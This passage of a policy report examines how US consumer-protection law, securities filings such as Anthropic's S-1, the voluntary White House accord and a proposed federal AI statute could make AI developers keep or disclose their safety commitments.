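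### Misleading customers

American consumer-protection law covers promises that no safety statute requires. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. In privacy cases, it has long treated a company's published policy as a promise to its users. A bank that chose an AI agent because the developer claimed to monitor all of the agent's actions would have been misled if the developer monitored only half of them.

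The FTC usually begins by ordering the company to stop, and the company faces large penalties if it breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. Such orders can also require regular outside assessments, so a case over a misleading safety claim could lead to the kind of audit the company had declined to arrange.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law. The FTC would find it easier to challenge a false claim to have completed a test than a statement like "we put safety first", which may be too vague for anyone to prove that it misled them. Consumer law therefore gives companies another reason to be vague. A company that sincerely announces a plan and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived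 anyone either.

### What Anthropic told investors

The legal documents that come closest to describing the tradeoff were written for investors. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks, compared with 38 pages in the rocket company SpaceX's filing. One risk is that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

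Anthropic also explained why slowing down would be expensive. It wrote in its draft prospectus that a steady, overlapping series of releases is a natural part of being at the frontier, and that new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue, Dagens PS reports. More than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This suggests that even a delay of weeks can cost a lot if a rival releases a better model in the meantime, though it doesn't mean a six-month delay would cost 80% of revenue, because many customers would have kept using the older models.

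Anthropic also wrote in the filing's risk section that it had "recently" chosen to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to improve its protection against theft, as Tech Trenches found. The filing came five weeks before Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise hostile to the company, accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk also makes the filing better evidence of the delay than the essay, though the dates in both come from Anthropic.

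Thezvi quotes another passage, in which Anthropic wrote that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Read literally, this means investors should not treat Amodei's September essay as a company schedule. That is consistent with the essay, in which Amodei did not promise a delay, and with the explanation Anthropic gave when it released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic said the call applied to future models able to automate AI research fully, not to current ones.

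The filing's disclaimer still matters to anyone who took the essay as a promise. If Anthropic had released models faster after September, it could have pointed to the disclaimer to show that it had never told investors it wouldn't. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. He also thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, which it adopted alone and which the disclaimer also left it free to do.

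### How investors discipline and silence a company

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the filing contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact it needed to include. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. These buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, but investors suing over later statements, such as Amodei's November essay, generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

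Before a company goes public, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission may ask it to substantiate the claims in its filing or say more about its risks, as the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains. Companies seldom face such questions about safety claims in their marketing.

But investors can recover only what they lost on their shares. Suppose a company announces a six-week safety delay but secretly starts training on the original schedule. Its shares might rise when the truth comes out, because its next model is closer than people thought, and investors would then have little to sue over. If the company hid a delay that let a rival overtake it, investors could have a strong case. Securities law therefore encourages companies to disclose what safety costs them, which the state laws don't require, but it does much less to make them keep a costly safety promise.

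The State of AI, a small website on the AI industry, makes the related objection that rules about what is material assume the worst outcome is financial. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. The site argues that Anthropic would be exposed if it played down a danger that one of its researchers describes in public. That gives the company a good reason to mention the danger, but not to give its estimate of the probability.

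The same liability can discourage a company from speaking. Around a share offering, a company limits what it says so that nobody can accuse it of promoting the shares outside the official documents. Anthropic cited these quiet-period rules in declining to comment on its filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Thezvi argued that if Anthropic published a new safety figure such as its log-perplexity soon after the offering, investors could ask why the filing had left it out and challenge every choice behind the number.

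Anthropic published its loss curve before the quiet period was due to end. The rules evidently didn't forbid this, but they may have delayed it or led lawyers to remove details. "We can't comment for legal reasons" becomes a much weaker explanation once the quiet period is over.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. This protects directors who choose safety over profit, but gives outsiders little recourse if they think the directors favored profit. Under Delaware law, only sizeable shareholders can sue over the balance, and courts usually defer to directors who made an informed decision. Public shareholders also can't vote the founders out, because the founders control the company through special shares.

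### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. A company that never hired an auditor would be embarrassed and might displease the President, but it would face no penalty under the accord.

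The commitment could still have legal effects through other laws. If a company told customers or investors that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when none had, it could be sued for misleading them. California could also sue if the statement was about catastrophic risk. A company can avoid these claims by saying nothing about its audit, so the first thing to look for is whether each signatory has named its auditor and published what the auditor was asked to check.

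### Amodei's outline of a federal law

The law that Amodei outlined in November would make several voluntary practices mandatory. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and a way to govern the overall pace of frontier AI development.

The speed limit, a compulsory wait of 60 days, would be the easiest to check. An inspector would need only two dates from the computing records, when the company finished training a model and when it first used that model to improve another. A voluntary delay is harder to check because it has to be measured against the schedule the company would otherwise have followed. As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company could still dispute which models and which research the rule covers.

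Thezvi supports most of the outline but doubts that it would constrain developers much. The major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, so requiring them to do so would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also asks who would audit the risk assessments and who would decide what they must contain. He thinks the companies have already retreated somewhat from their promise to give embedded evaluators employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. A statute could set the minimum access, which a voluntary promise leaves to the company.

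Amodei also wants to keep ordinary liability for harm. Under his outline, a company that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the damage even if it had complied with every AI safety law. This would reduce the advantage of a vague framework, because a court could find the company careless whatever its framework promised. Liability also has no $1 million cap. But it works only after someone has been harmed and can prove the cause, and the damage from a large enough catastrophe would exceed what any company could pay. Amodei and thezvi agree that liability can't replace regulation.

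Federal law may decide how much of this survives. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override one, and California's act gives way wherever federal law does so. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum standard. Thezvi would let Congress override the states on subjects such as content labelling and child safety, but not on frontier models. If Congress replaced the state laws with a duty to publish a framework but not to follow it, the public would lose the only provision that makes a developer's own commitments enforceable.
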